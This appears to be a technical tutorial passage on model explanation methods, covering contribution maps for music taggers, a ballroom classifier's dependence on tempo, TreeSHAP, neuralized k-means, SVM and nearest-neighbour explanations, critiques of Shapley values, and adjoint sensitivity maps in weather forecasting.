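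The best way to check that a piece is quiet may be to look at its loudest moment, so attention to loud passages isn't necessarily a mistake. But the attention map doesn't show whether that moment counted for or against "quiet". The weights are also the same for every tag, so the same map would have to serve as the explanation for "quiet", "piano" and "no vocal".

For the second kind, the researchers gave one moment all the weight in the last attention layer and recorded every tag's score. They repeated this for each moment to produce a separate map for each tag, called a contribution map. The contribution map for "no vocal" differed from the attention map. In another example, the map for "quiet" lit up at a short silence.

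These maps are more informative because they measure an effect on a particular tag. Their values need not add up to the score, so they are not contributions in the sense of completeness. Each value shows approximately how strongly one moment would support the tag on its own. It is not exact because the first attention layer has already mixed in information from other moments. Won and colleagues give only a few examples as evidence, and they did not check the maps by removing the marked sound. They also found both the map and the tag's cause hard to interpret when the tag concerned a longer stretch of music.

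### Properties that have no place in the recording

*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) examines a neural network that distinguished seven ballroom dances and classified 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. Tempo, which is a property of a whole passage and not of any single moment, was decisive in its classifications. Sturm uses "horse" to mean a system that only appears to perform its task, like the horse Clever Hans.

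The network's input describes repetition in the music. For each ten-second passage, a program shifts a description of the sound by up to four seconds and measures how well the shifted copy matches the original. If the music has a beat every half second, the match is good at a shift of half a second.

Sturm sped up or slowed down each correctly classified recording in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the classifier's answer changed. Changes of at most 6% reduced accuracy from 92% to 14%, the level of guessing. Equally small changes to only the 16 misclassified recordings raised accuracy to 100%. Shifting the pitch by up to 16% without changing the speed had little effect.

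The 14% is a worst case, because each recording got the change that made the network fail. In a broader test, Sturm altered every recording by 32 different amounts, up to 15% in either direction. The network still recognised 66% of the altered waltzes, but only about 47% of the altered cha-chas.

Two further experiments showed that rhythm mattered little. When the input was a regular series of noise bursts, the network's answer depended mainly on their rate. Accenting every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make "waltz" the top answer. When Sturm changed the tempo of all the cha-cha, jive and tango test recordings to about 130 beats per minute, the network classified every one as tango.

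Whether this makes the network a "horse" depends on the task. Competition rules prescribe a tempo for each dance, so tempo is a reasonable clue to which dance suits a recording. But the creators of the collection wanted to test whether software could recognise rhythmic patterns, and the network's high accuracy is poor evidence that it can.

A map over time would not have revealed the dependence on tempo. At 120 beats per minute, ten seconds of music contain 20 beats separated by 19 half-second intervals. Masking one beat in the middle destroys two intervals and leaves 17 intact, so each beat would receive a little credit. A network that recognised the drum sound could produce the same map. Playing the music 5% faster, by contrast, shortens all 19 intervals to 0.476 seconds but barely changes the drum sound.

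Representing the input differently can sometimes give a property like tempo a location. For example, a heatmap over the ballroom network's time shifts would show the beat as a bright spot at half a second. This works for tempo only because the input was designed to measure repetition.

Spectrogram maps have the same problem with tuning, which shifts notes along the frequency axis. An orchestra that tunes its A to 415 Hz instead of 440 plays every note about a semitone lower. A map can mark the notes at either tuning, but it doesn't show whether the classifier depends on their exact pitch or on another property, such as the instrument playing them.

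Form, the order of a piece's sections, is harder still. Swapping the verse and the chorus leaves all the same sounds in the recording, so no patch contains the order. If the chorus occurs twice, masking one copy may also leave the output unchanged, as with the two dogs in a photograph. Sometimes no map is needed to rule out form, because a network that receives only four seconds of music cannot use the form of a whole song.

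### Changing the property itself

For these properties, the better test is to change the property throughout the recording and measure the score. The studies above did this for speed, pitch and frequency content, and the same approach could work for form:

| Property | Change | Keep the same | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Speed up or slow down | Pitch | Change the speed, then restore it |
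| Tuning | Raise or lower every note | Speed | Shift the pitch, then shift it back |
| Frequency content | Filter out a band | All other frequencies | Filter out a different band |
| Form | Rearrange the sections | The sound of each section | Cut at the same places and rejoin in the original order |

As with retouched photographs, the controls show whether the classifier is reacting to the processing instead of the property. For gradual changes such as tempo, it helps to test several amounts and plot the score against them, because a single setting can miss a narrow range in which the answer changes. The ballroom network, for example, classified the altered recordings as tango within a range of only 1.5 beats per minute.

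## Maps for trees, kernel machines, nearest neighbours and clusters

A gradient is only useful if a small change to the input changes the score. A decision tree that asks whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 gives the same output at 31,000 and at 90,000, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. Other common models fail in similar ways:

| Model | What goes wrong with gradients | What to use instead |
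|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | The output is constant between thresholds | TreeSHAP |
| Nearest neighbours | The vote is constant until a neighbour changes | A rewritten score and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |
| Support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel | The score flattens out near training examples | A rewritten score and LRP |
| k-means clusters | The assignment is constant within a cluster | A rewritten score and LRP |
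| Linear SVM | Nothing | Each input multiplied by its weight |

Masking works on all of these models, but it takes many queries, and removing a single part of the input often leaves a tree's prediction or the nearest neighbours' vote unchanged. The methods in this section use the structure of the trained model to avoid both problems.

### Shapley values for trees

Tree models usually add up or average the outputs of hundreds of trees. An early explanation method by Saabas followed the input down each tree and recorded how the average output changed at each question. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that this method can lower a feature's attribution when the feature becomes more important.

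Suppose a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. The tree splits first on fever and then on cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the first split raises the average from 20 to 40 and the second raises it to 80, so fever is credited with 20 and cough with 40.

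A second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough, and asks about cough first. Its average is 25, which rises to 50 after the question about cough and to 90 after the one about fever. Cough now matters more than before, but its attribution has fallen from 40 to 25. Shapley values average over both orders and avoid this problem:

| Method | Fever, first tree | Cough, first tree | Fever, second tree | Cough, second tree |
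|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the path | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley values | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's intuitions, but not that they describe a model well.

Computing exact Shapley values normally requires the score for every combination of features. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) explain in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that TreeSHAP avoids this because a tree is a sum of paths. Each path contributes the value of its leaf if the input meets all the conditions along it, and 0 otherwise.

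Take one input and one reference. On a given path, let a be the number of features for which only the input meets the conditions, and b the number for which only the reference does. Features for which both meet the conditions make no difference. If neither meets the conditions for some feature, the path contributes nothing. Otherwise, the path contributes its leaf value only when all the a features come from the input and all the b features come from the reference. The Shapley formula then shrinks to

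R = leaf value × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each of the a features

R = −leaf value × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each of the b features

In the second tree, we can compare a patient who has both symptoms with one who has neither. The path to the leaf with value 90 requires both symptoms, so a = 2 and b = 0, and each symptom gets 45. The path to the leaf with value 10 requires a cough but no fever, so a = 1 and b = 1, and cough gets 5 while fever gets −5. The totals are 40 for fever and 50 for cough, which add up to 90, the difference between the tree's outputs for the two patients.

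TreeSHAP adds up these values over all paths and trees, and averages them if there are several references. The work therefore depends on the number of leaves rather than the number of combinations. Lundberg and colleagues used their version to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds, although the trees' 100 features have about 10³⁰ combinations. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a faster algorithm that gives exact values in linear time.

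The tree structure also makes it practical to compute interactions between pairs of features, which distinguish AND from OR. In the first tree, fever and cough each get 20 on their own, and the pair gets another 20.

### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP has two versions, which handle absent features differently. The interventional version takes the missing values from a reference collection. The path-dependent version needs no such collection, because wherever the tree splits on an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way.

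The versions agree in the example above, where fever and cough are independent. They can disagree when the symptoms tend to occur together. Suppose that of ten training patients, six had both symptoms, two had neither, one had only a fever and one had only a cough. The tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to the rest, so the average is 48, and the attributions for a patient with both symptoms must add up to 32:

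| Version | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 16 | 16 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about fever first | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about cough first | 9.7 | 22.3 |

The two trees give the same answer for every patient, but the path-dependent version explains them differently. If only the cough is known and the tree tests for fever first, the algorithm gives the fever branch a weight of 7/10, because seven of the ten patients had a fever. But six of the seven patients with a cough had a fever, so the correct conditional weight is 6/7. With correct conditional weights, each symptom would get 16, whichever symptom the tree tested first.

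*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the same point with another pair of equivalent trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the path-dependent version as an imperfect attempt to compute conditional Shapley values, and notes that the interventional version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Like LRP, the path-dependent version therefore lacks implementation invariance.

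The interventional version is the better choice when a suitable reference collection is available, although it may combine values that never occur together in real patients. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP software uses this version by default when the user supplies reference data. The name "TreeSHAP" alone doesn't identify which version was used, and the choice can reverse the order of two features.

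Laberge and Pequignot also extend the method to categorical variables that take up several columns, such as a car's colour, by treating those columns as one input part. The SHAP software did not support this when they wrote.

### Rewriting k-means as a network

Neuralization rewrites a distance-based model, which has no paths to add up, as a layered network without retraining it, so that LRP can pass the score back to the inputs. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for k-means, which groups data by assigning each input to the nearest central point, or centroid.

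To explain why an input x belongs to cluster c, with centroid μ_c, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Compare c with each rival cluster k by subtracting squared distances: h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖². A positive value means that x is closer to c.
2. Expand the squares. The terms in x² cancel, which leaves a linear layer, h_k = w_k · x + b_k, with w_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b_k = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖².
3. Take the smallest h_k, because x belongs to c only if c beats every rival.

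Kauffmann and colleagues use a smooth minimum in step 3, which gives the score

f_c = −log Σ_k exp(−β h_k)

This is the logarithm of the odds that x belongs to c if membership is a matter of degree. A larger β concentrates the score on the closest rival. LRP first divides the score among the rivals:

R_k = f_c × exp(−β h_k) / Σ_l exp(−β h_l)

It then divides each rival's share among the inputs, using an LRP rule for linear layers.

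Suppose the cluster's centroid is (3, 0), its rivals are at (0, 0) and (3, 4), and the input is (2, 1). The squared distances are 2, 5 and 10, so h is 3 for the first rival and 8 for the second. With β = 1, the first rival gets over 99% of the relevance. It differs from the cluster's centroid only in the first coordinate, so a map of the assignment marks that coordinate. A map against the second rival alone would mark the second coordinate, where those two centroids differ.

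Kauffmann and colleagues used this to split a map into one part for each rival cluster. In their tests on handwritten digits, they fixed the clusters to match the ten digits so they could judge whether the maps made sense. For a handwritten 0, the evidence against "1" and the evidence against "3" were in different parts of the image.

They also replaced pixels in order of attribution and measured how quickly the cluster score fell. LRP did better than squared gradients and gradient times input, but worse than Integrated Gradients and a local linear approximation. Those two methods took much more computation because they first had to search for a nearby reference on the cluster's boundary. The test also favoured them because it replaced pixels with values from the same reference.

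Maps can also help to judge clusters that don't match existing labels. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered newsgroup messages with a version of k-means that uses a Gaussian kernel. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%. But in two messages from different newsgroups that shared a cluster, the maps highlighted "evidence", along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". The cluster seems to have captured a topic that the newsgroup labels don't reflect, though a few selected messages can't show how many clusters are meaningful.

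In *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) applied the method to share prices from 1992 to 2012. For each trading day, they computed the 45 correlations between ten industrial sectors, and they used k-means to sort the days into eight market states. For each state, they picked the correlation that most often had the highest attribution. Small neural networks given only these eight correlations predicted the correct state 89.5% of the time.

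Networks with eight randomly chosen correlations did noticeably worse, but Wand and colleagues drew those only from the correlations the maps had not selected. K-means uses all 45 correlations to compute the distance to a centroid, so the result also doesn't show that it depends mainly on eight. Sector correlations move together, so a few can predict a state even if the rest contribute as much to the assignment.

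### Gaussian support vector machines

A Gaussian SVM compares the input with stored training examples, called support vectors. Let u_i be the positive examples and u_j the negative ones. The score is

f(x) = Σ_i α_i exp(−γ‖x − u_i‖²) − Σ_j α_j exp(−γ‖x − u_j‖²) + θ

Training determines the weights α and the constant θ. The setting γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The sign of f gives the class.

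The gradient of this score can be badly misleading. Suppose there is one input value, with a positive example at 2, a negative one at 0, α and γ equal to 1 and no constant. An input of 3 scores about 0.37, so it is classified as positive. The gradient there is about −0.74, because moving back towards 2 would make the input more similar to the positive example. Gradient times input is about −2.2, as if the input counted against the positive class, even though lowering it would also bring it closer to the negative example.

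Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite the SVM in these steps:

1. Let P be the sum over the positive examples and N the sum over the negative ones. If θ is positive, add it to P. If it is negative, add its absolute value to N. The class is positive when P is greater than N.
2. Take logarithms, which don't change which side is greater. The new score is g(x) = (1/γ) × (log P − log N).
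3. Write this score as a comparison of every positive example with every negative one:

z_ij = (x − m_ij) · w_ij + b_ij

Here m_ij = (u_i + u_j)/2 is the midpoint of the pair, w_ij = 2(u_i − u_j) is the direction from the negative example to the positive one, and b_ij = (1/γ) log(α_i/α_j).

4. Combine the pairs with a smooth maximum over the positive examples and a smooth minimum over the negative ones:

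g(x) = smin_j smax_i z_ij

where smax of a list of numbers a is (1/γ) log Σ exp(γa), and smin is −(1/γ) log Σ exp(−γa).

The one-dimensional example has only one pair, and g(x) = 4x − 4. At x = 3 the new score is 8 and its gradient is 4, so the input now correctly counts towards the positive class.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k training examples closest to the input. If k is odd, a class needs q = (k + 1)/2 votes to win. With k = 3, for example, the positive class wins if the second-nearest positive example is closer than the second-nearest negative one. Bley and colleagues therefore use the score

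g(x) = (squared distance to the q-th nearest negative example) − (squared distance to the q-th nearest positive example)

Written as a network, this has the same first layer as the SVM, but without the constants b_ij. The next layer takes the q-th largest z_ij over the positive examples, and the last layer takes the q-th smallest result over the negative examples.

For a single nearest neighbour, take a positive example at (2, 0), a negative one at (0, 0) and the input (3, 5):

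- The squared distances are 26 to the positive example and 34 to the negative one, so the classifier answers "positive" with evidence of 34 − 26 = 8.
- The midpoint is (1, 0) and the direction is 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0).
- The input minus the midpoint is (2, 5). Multiplying this by the direction, one coordinate at a time, gives the attributions (8, 0).

The second coordinate gets nothing, even though the input is far from both examples in that coordinate. This is correct, because changing the 5 to 500 would increase both squared distances by the same amount.

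With more neighbours or support vectors, the attribution of feature d is a weighted sum over pairs:

R_d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j × (x_d − η m_ij,d) × w_ij,d

The weights p_i and p_j determine how much each example counts. For an SVM, the most influential support vectors count most. For nearest neighbours, the default settings give equal weight to the k nearest examples of each class.

The setting η determines the point the method measures from. At η = 1 this is the midpoint, which gives (8, 0) in the example. At η = 0 it is zero, which gives (12, 0), the same as gradient times input for the rewritten score. Bley and colleagues recommend η = 0.8 for nearest neighbours. This gives (8.8, 0), so the attributions don't add up to the evidence of 8.

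A thousand positive and a thousand negative examples form a million pairs, but the sum over pairs splits into separate sums over the examples of each class. A map therefore takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the original model. The rewritten network also gives the same class as the original for every input, which was not guaranteed for the smooth models that Baehrens and colleagues fitted to such classifiers.

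Bley and colleagues used the method to study ratings of 4,894 white wines. For an SVM with a small γ, the attributions were almost linear in each chemical measurement. For one with a larger γ, moderate sugar counted towards a high rating, while very low or high sugar counted against it. In wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality, perhaps because sugar makes these wines taste saltier. Both SVMs were trained on the same wines, so deciding which better describes taste would require knowing which predicts new ratings better.

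### The 2025 evaluation

Bley and colleagues tested their maps on 11 data sets, with an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier for each. They removed features in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, replacing them with values that fitted the remaining features. After each step they recorded 1 if the classifier still gave its original answer and −1 if the answer had changed. A lower average means that the map ranked decisive features higher.

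For SVMs, LRP ranked first on six data sets and second on two. It ranked third on the other three, behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the car and raisin data, and behind squared gradients and masking on the rice data. For nearest neighbours, it beat both masking one feature at a time and SHAP, which here means estimating Shapley values by sampling, on nine of the 11. These are some of the nearest-neighbour results:

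| Data set | LRP | Masking | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (medical images) | 0.267 | 0.718 | 0.728 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (medical images) | 0.189 | 0.880 | 0.850 |
| Wine quality | 0.393 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Raisin | 0.623 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Rice | 0.683 | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Car evaluation | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.067 |

LRP's lead was largest on the images. Removing one pixel rarely changes which examples are nearest, so masking single pixels gives almost no information. The methods performed much more similarly on tables with few features. SHAP did better on the car and rice data, and LRP's lead on the raisin data was smaller than the standard deviation.

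The method's inventors also ran the test, and they used only ten random removal sequences for each SHAP explanation. That is very few for an image, because each pixel's attribution is then an average of just ten changes, most of them probably zero. More sequences might narrow the gap, but they would require far more than two model evaluations.

The comparison also mixes two improvements, because LRP explained the rewritten score while the competing methods explained the original output. For SVMs, Bley and colleagues separated the two by applying gradient times input to both scores. Rewriting the score improved the results on every data set, and replacing gradient times input with their LRP rules improved them further. A similar test for nearest neighbours would apply SHAP to the difference in squared distances, which changes with almost every pixel. Without that test, we can't tell how much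 of LRP's lead on the images comes from LRP itself.

### Does the map explain the original model?

The obvious objection to these maps is that they explain a different function. The rewritten score has the same sign as the original everywhere, so it gives the same classes and has the same decision boundary, but its values differ. In the one-dimensional SVM example, the two scores are:

| Input | Original score | Rewritten score |
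|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.0000001 | 20 |

As the input increases beyond 2, the original score falls towards zero while the rewritten score keeps rising. At an input of 6, the original score is low because the input is unlike any stored example, while the rewritten score is high because the input is much farther from the negative example than from the positive one.

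The rewritten score is reasonable to explain when the goal is to understand why the SVM chose the positive class. The class depends only on which side of the boundary the input is on, and the original score's peak at a stored example has little to do with that. At the boundary, the gradients of both scores point in the same direction. The 2025 evaluation also supports this use, because it recorded whether the class changed.

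However, the map can mislead someone who uses the SVM's score as a measure of confidence. At 6, the map would show strong evidence for the positive class, although the original score is almost zero. A map of that score should come from applying a method such as Integrated Gradients or Shapley values directly to it.

Models that predict a quantity have the same problem. Bley and colleagues also explained a model, similar in structure to an SVM, that predicts how unevenly electric charge is distributed in a molecule. A chemist wants to know why the prediction has a particular size, but matching signs guarantees only that the rewritten model agrees with the original on whether the prediction is above or below a chosen level.

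The k-means network is less open to this objection because it reproduces the cluster score exactly. But ordinary k-means only assigns each example to its nearest centroid, so whoever makes the map has to choose β. Networks with different structures can also produce the same score. For k-means with a Gaussian kernel, Kauffmann and colleagues describe two networks with identical outputs, one starting from squared distances and the other from linear comparisons between pairs of examples. They prefer the second because its first layer corresponds to directions in the input, although it needs many more units. LRP can give different maps for the two, so anyone reporting a map should state which network they used.

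### A text classifier with and without a neural network

A linear SVM's score is already a sum over inputs, so the model needs no rewriting. The formula for the horse classifier in "Finding shortcuts in image classifiers" also works for text, with words in place of the entries of a Fisher vector.

*What is relevant in a text document?* compares such an SVM with a convolutional neural network. Both sorted newsgroup messages into 20 topics, and on 7,532 test messages the SVM was 80.10% accurate and the network 80.19%. The SVM received word counts adjusted for how common each word is, while the network received word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for related words.

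For one message about space, the SVM's map for the topic "medicine" gave large attributions to "the", "is" and "of", and showed "sickness" as evidence against the topic. The network's map concentrated on fewer words, most of them related to the topic. The word "weightlessness" didn't occur in the training messages, so the SVM couldn't use it, but the network could still use it as evidence for "space".

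The paper takes such examples as a sign that the network gives better explanations. But the SVM's map is an exact breakdown of its score, so any strange words in the map are ones the classifier relies on. For example, the name "henry" ranked high for "space", and 79% of its occurrences in the training messages were in that topic, so the map correctly revealed a shortcut.

To compare the models numerically, the researchers used the attributions to combine each message's words into a summary vector. They then measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the topic from these vectors, and called the result the explanatory power index:

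| Model and attributions | Index |
|---|---|
| Network, one attribution per number in each word vector | 0.8076 |
| Network, one attribution per word | 0.7847 |
| SVM, one attribution per word | 0.7978 |

The network's lead over the SVM is statistically significant only at the 0.10 level, which is weak evidence. The lead also disappears when the network gets one attribution per word, as in an ordinary text heatmap.

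The index measures how useful the attributions are for sorting messages by topic, not how faithful they are to the classifier. If a classifier relies on "the" and "of", a faithful map has to mark those words, which will probably lower its index.

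## Maps for programs, simulators and human observers

Masking needs only a system's outputs, so it can also produce a heatmap for tax software, a weather simulation or a person pressing one of two buttons. For some of these, though, the map explains almost nothing about how they produce their outputs.

### Exclusive-or and other rules

Exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let both inputs be 1, with a reference of 0:

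| Inputs left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only a | 1 |
| Only b | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Whichever input comes first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, both Shapley values are 0, so the map is blank even though changing either input would flip the output. Completeness doesn't help, because the input and the reference have the same output and there is no difference to divide. The interaction measure from "Computing a map by masking the input" detects the dependence, giving −2, compared with 1 for AND and −1 for OR.

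A different reference can give the inputs nonzero scores, but it doesn't make the map more useful. If the reference is all four input combinations, the average output is ½. This average stays at ½ when one input is known and falls to 0 when both are known, so each input gets a score of −¼.

Checksums behave the same way on a larger scale. Suppose a program accepts a 16-digit number if its digits add up to a multiple of 10. A random number has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, and knowing 15 of the digits doesn't change that chance. It rises to 1 only when the last digit of a valid number is revealed. Any digit can be last, so each gets an equal share of the increase, 0.9/16, or about 0.056. If a program instead accepts only one stored number, each digit of that number gets about 0.063. Both maps are evenly coloured, although the first program accepts a quadrillion numbers.

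In a table look-up, the map depends on entries that the program doesn't read. Let a two-digit binary address select one of four values:

| Address | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

For address 11 and reference 00, the Shapley values of the two digits are −2.5 and 4.5. Changing the value at address 10 from 2 to 20 reverses both signs, giving 6.5 and −4.5, although the program still reads only the 7 at address 11.

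Branching code has a similar problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a rule that returns the second input if the first is 1, and the third input otherwise. For (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the third input is not used. With all eight input combinations as the reference, the Shapley values are −¼, −⅜ and ⅛. The third input gets ⅛ because it would raise the output on the other branch. A programmer who wants to know why this run returned 0 would learn more from a list of the lines that ran.

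### How hard exact values are to compute

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied which logical formulas allow exact Shapley values to be computed without going through every combination of inputs. They assumed that the inputs vary independently.

Computing Shapley values is at least as hard as counting the input combinations that a formula accepts. The values add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who can compute them can also find the average. If all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely, multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the count. For many formulas, this counting is #P-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential work in the worst case.

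| System | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Decision trees and binary decision diagrams | Polynomial time |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | Polynomial time |
| Formulas that join several ANDs by OR | #P-hard |
| Probability from a logistic regression | #P-hard |

In a decomposable circuit, the branches of each AND use different inputs, so their averages multiply. In a deterministic circuit, the branches of each OR are never true together, so their averages add. If the branches of an AND share inputs, or the branches of an OR can be true together, multiplying or adding their averages can give the wrong result.

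The last row comes from *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). Although logistic regression is among the simplest models in use, its Shapley values are hard to compute because of the step that turns the raw score into a probability. The raw score is linear, so with independent inputs each of its Shapley values is an input's weight times that input's distance from its mean.

For ANDs joined by OR, Arenas and colleagues also proved, under widely believed assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can reliably approximate the values or decide which of two inputs has the higher one. Sampling can still be useful, because the approximation result concerns error relative to the size of the value. If the output is 0 or 1, each sampled change is between −1 and 1, so the average of 10,000 independent samples has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many inputs there are. That is accurate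 enough for a value of 0.3 but not for one of 0.0001, which would hardly show on a heatmap.

### The logic-based critique

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their colleagues argue, using a criterion from logic, that even exact Shapley values mislead. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. It is irreducible if removing any member breaks that guarantee. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

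*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example of a decision tree with four inputs that returns 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The tree is like an alarm that has an off switch and three sensors, and rings only when it is on and exactly one sensor fires. When the alarm is on and no sensor has fired, it is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the alarm is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But the switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor has −0.12.

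Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe an even smaller case:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output of 1. But its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second input gets 0.25. When neither input is known, the average output is 0.75, and learning the first input raises it to 1. When the second input is known, the average is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1. The two effects cancel, as they did for exclusive-or.

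To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all 1,048,544 pairs of a function and an input:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
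| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The critics' papers discuss three objections. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the early examples might have been rare cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of binary inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous functions with the same fault. These results don't show how often the problem affects trained classifiers. Most of the four-input functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to reproduce.

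The 2024 paper also mentions the objection that the early examples treat class labels as numbers. This matters for the two-input table because, if 1, 1.5 and −0.5 were only names of classes, the natural score would be 1 when the output is the original class and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values would then be ½ for the first input and 0 for the second, as the critics want. Létoffé and colleagues avoid the objection by presenting the outputs as quantities. The objection doesn't affect the alarm, because swapping its two outputs changes only the signs of the Shapley values.

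The most serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection because an input essential to a prediction can get a Shapley value of 0. The paper also cites an earlier claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that an input with no influence on the prediction gets 0. That claim seems to conflict with the alarm example.

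The objection is still sound. An input is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero only if it never changes the output in any combination. The alarm's switch changes the output when exactly one sensor fires. If we know only that the alarm is on, the probability that it rings doubles from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive value reflects this. The examples do show that readers can't use a Shapley value to identify which inputs guarantee the output, and people who try will make mistakes. They don't justify Marques-Silva and Huang's claim that the whole concept is "fundamentally flawed", or the advice in *The Explanation Game* (2025) to abandon existing versions wherever explanations must be rigorous.

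### Sets that guarantee the output

Irreducible sufficient sets are an alternative to a heatmap. They have a counterpart in the smallest sets of inputs whose change can alter the output:

| System and input | Irreducible sufficient sets | Smallest sets that can alter the output |
|---|---|---|
| AND, both inputs 1 | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| OR, both inputs 1 | {a}, {b} | {a, b} |
| Exclusive-or, both inputs 1 | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
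| Silent alarm | {all three sensors} | Each sensor alone |

Like learned masks, these sets distinguish AND from OR, but not AND from exclusive-or, because those two rules differ only when both inputs change.

Létoffé and colleagues also turn the sets back into numbers. They score each group of inputs 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, then compute Shapley values from these scores. The alarm's switch gets 0 and each sensor gets ⅓. But AND and OR both get (½, ½) again, so the sets are more informative than the numbers.

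A guarantee has to hold for every possible input, so the sets can be large. The only sufficient set for a valid checksum contains all 16 digits. Finding a set is fast for decision trees but hard for many other models. nuSHAP, software by Létoffé and colleagues, can avoid this difficulty by checking only a sample of inputs, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

They compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the standard SHAP software on 11 data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five inputs. The mean overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.84. Low overlap also can't show which ranking is better, since the two programs compute different quantities.

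### Weather simulators

A weather simulator starts from the temperature, wind and moisture at every point of a grid and calculates how they change in small time steps. Meteorologists often want to know which of these starting values a forecast is sensitive to. Changing them one at a time would take far too many runs, so they use an adjoint model, which computes the gradient of one forecast quantity J with respect to all starting values at once:

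∂J/∂a_j = Σ_k (∂b_k/∂a_j) × ∂J/∂b_k

Here a_j is a starting value and b_k is a value in the finished forecast. The adjoint model applies this formula to each time step, from the last to the first. This is the chain rule, which backpropagation also uses, and it produces a gradient map of the atmosphere.

In *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, Errico (1997) demonstrates this on a cyclone that developed rapidly in February 1982. The forecast covered 24 hours, and J was the average rotation of the lower atmosphere inside a square around the storm. One adjoint run, which took about as much computation as the forecast, produced maps for wind, temperature and moisture. J was most sensitive to changes roughly 3.6 kilometres up, whereas someone relying on simple theories of cyclones would look near the ground or at the top of the weather layer. At the most sensitive points, changing the temperature by 1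 degree had about nine times the effect of changing the wind by 1 metre per second.

Errico then tested the moisture map by changing the moisture by up to 1 gram per kilogram of air across an area 2,000 kilometres wide, adding it where the map was positive and removing it where the map was negative. The map predicted that the storm's rotation would increase by 14%, and a full simulation gave 12%. When he added moisture everywhere instead, the effect was a seventh as large, because the positive and negative areas largely cancelled out. A forecaster who had tried only that change could have concluded that moisture hardly mattered.

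The method works because the equations are mostly smooth and a small change has a physical meaning. Nobody knows the starting temperature exactly, so the map shows how much a plausible measurement error would matter. Meteorologists can use the map to decide where to send aircraft for extra measurements. Errico warns that they need to consider more than sensitivity, because extra measurements won't help much where the starting values are already accurate.

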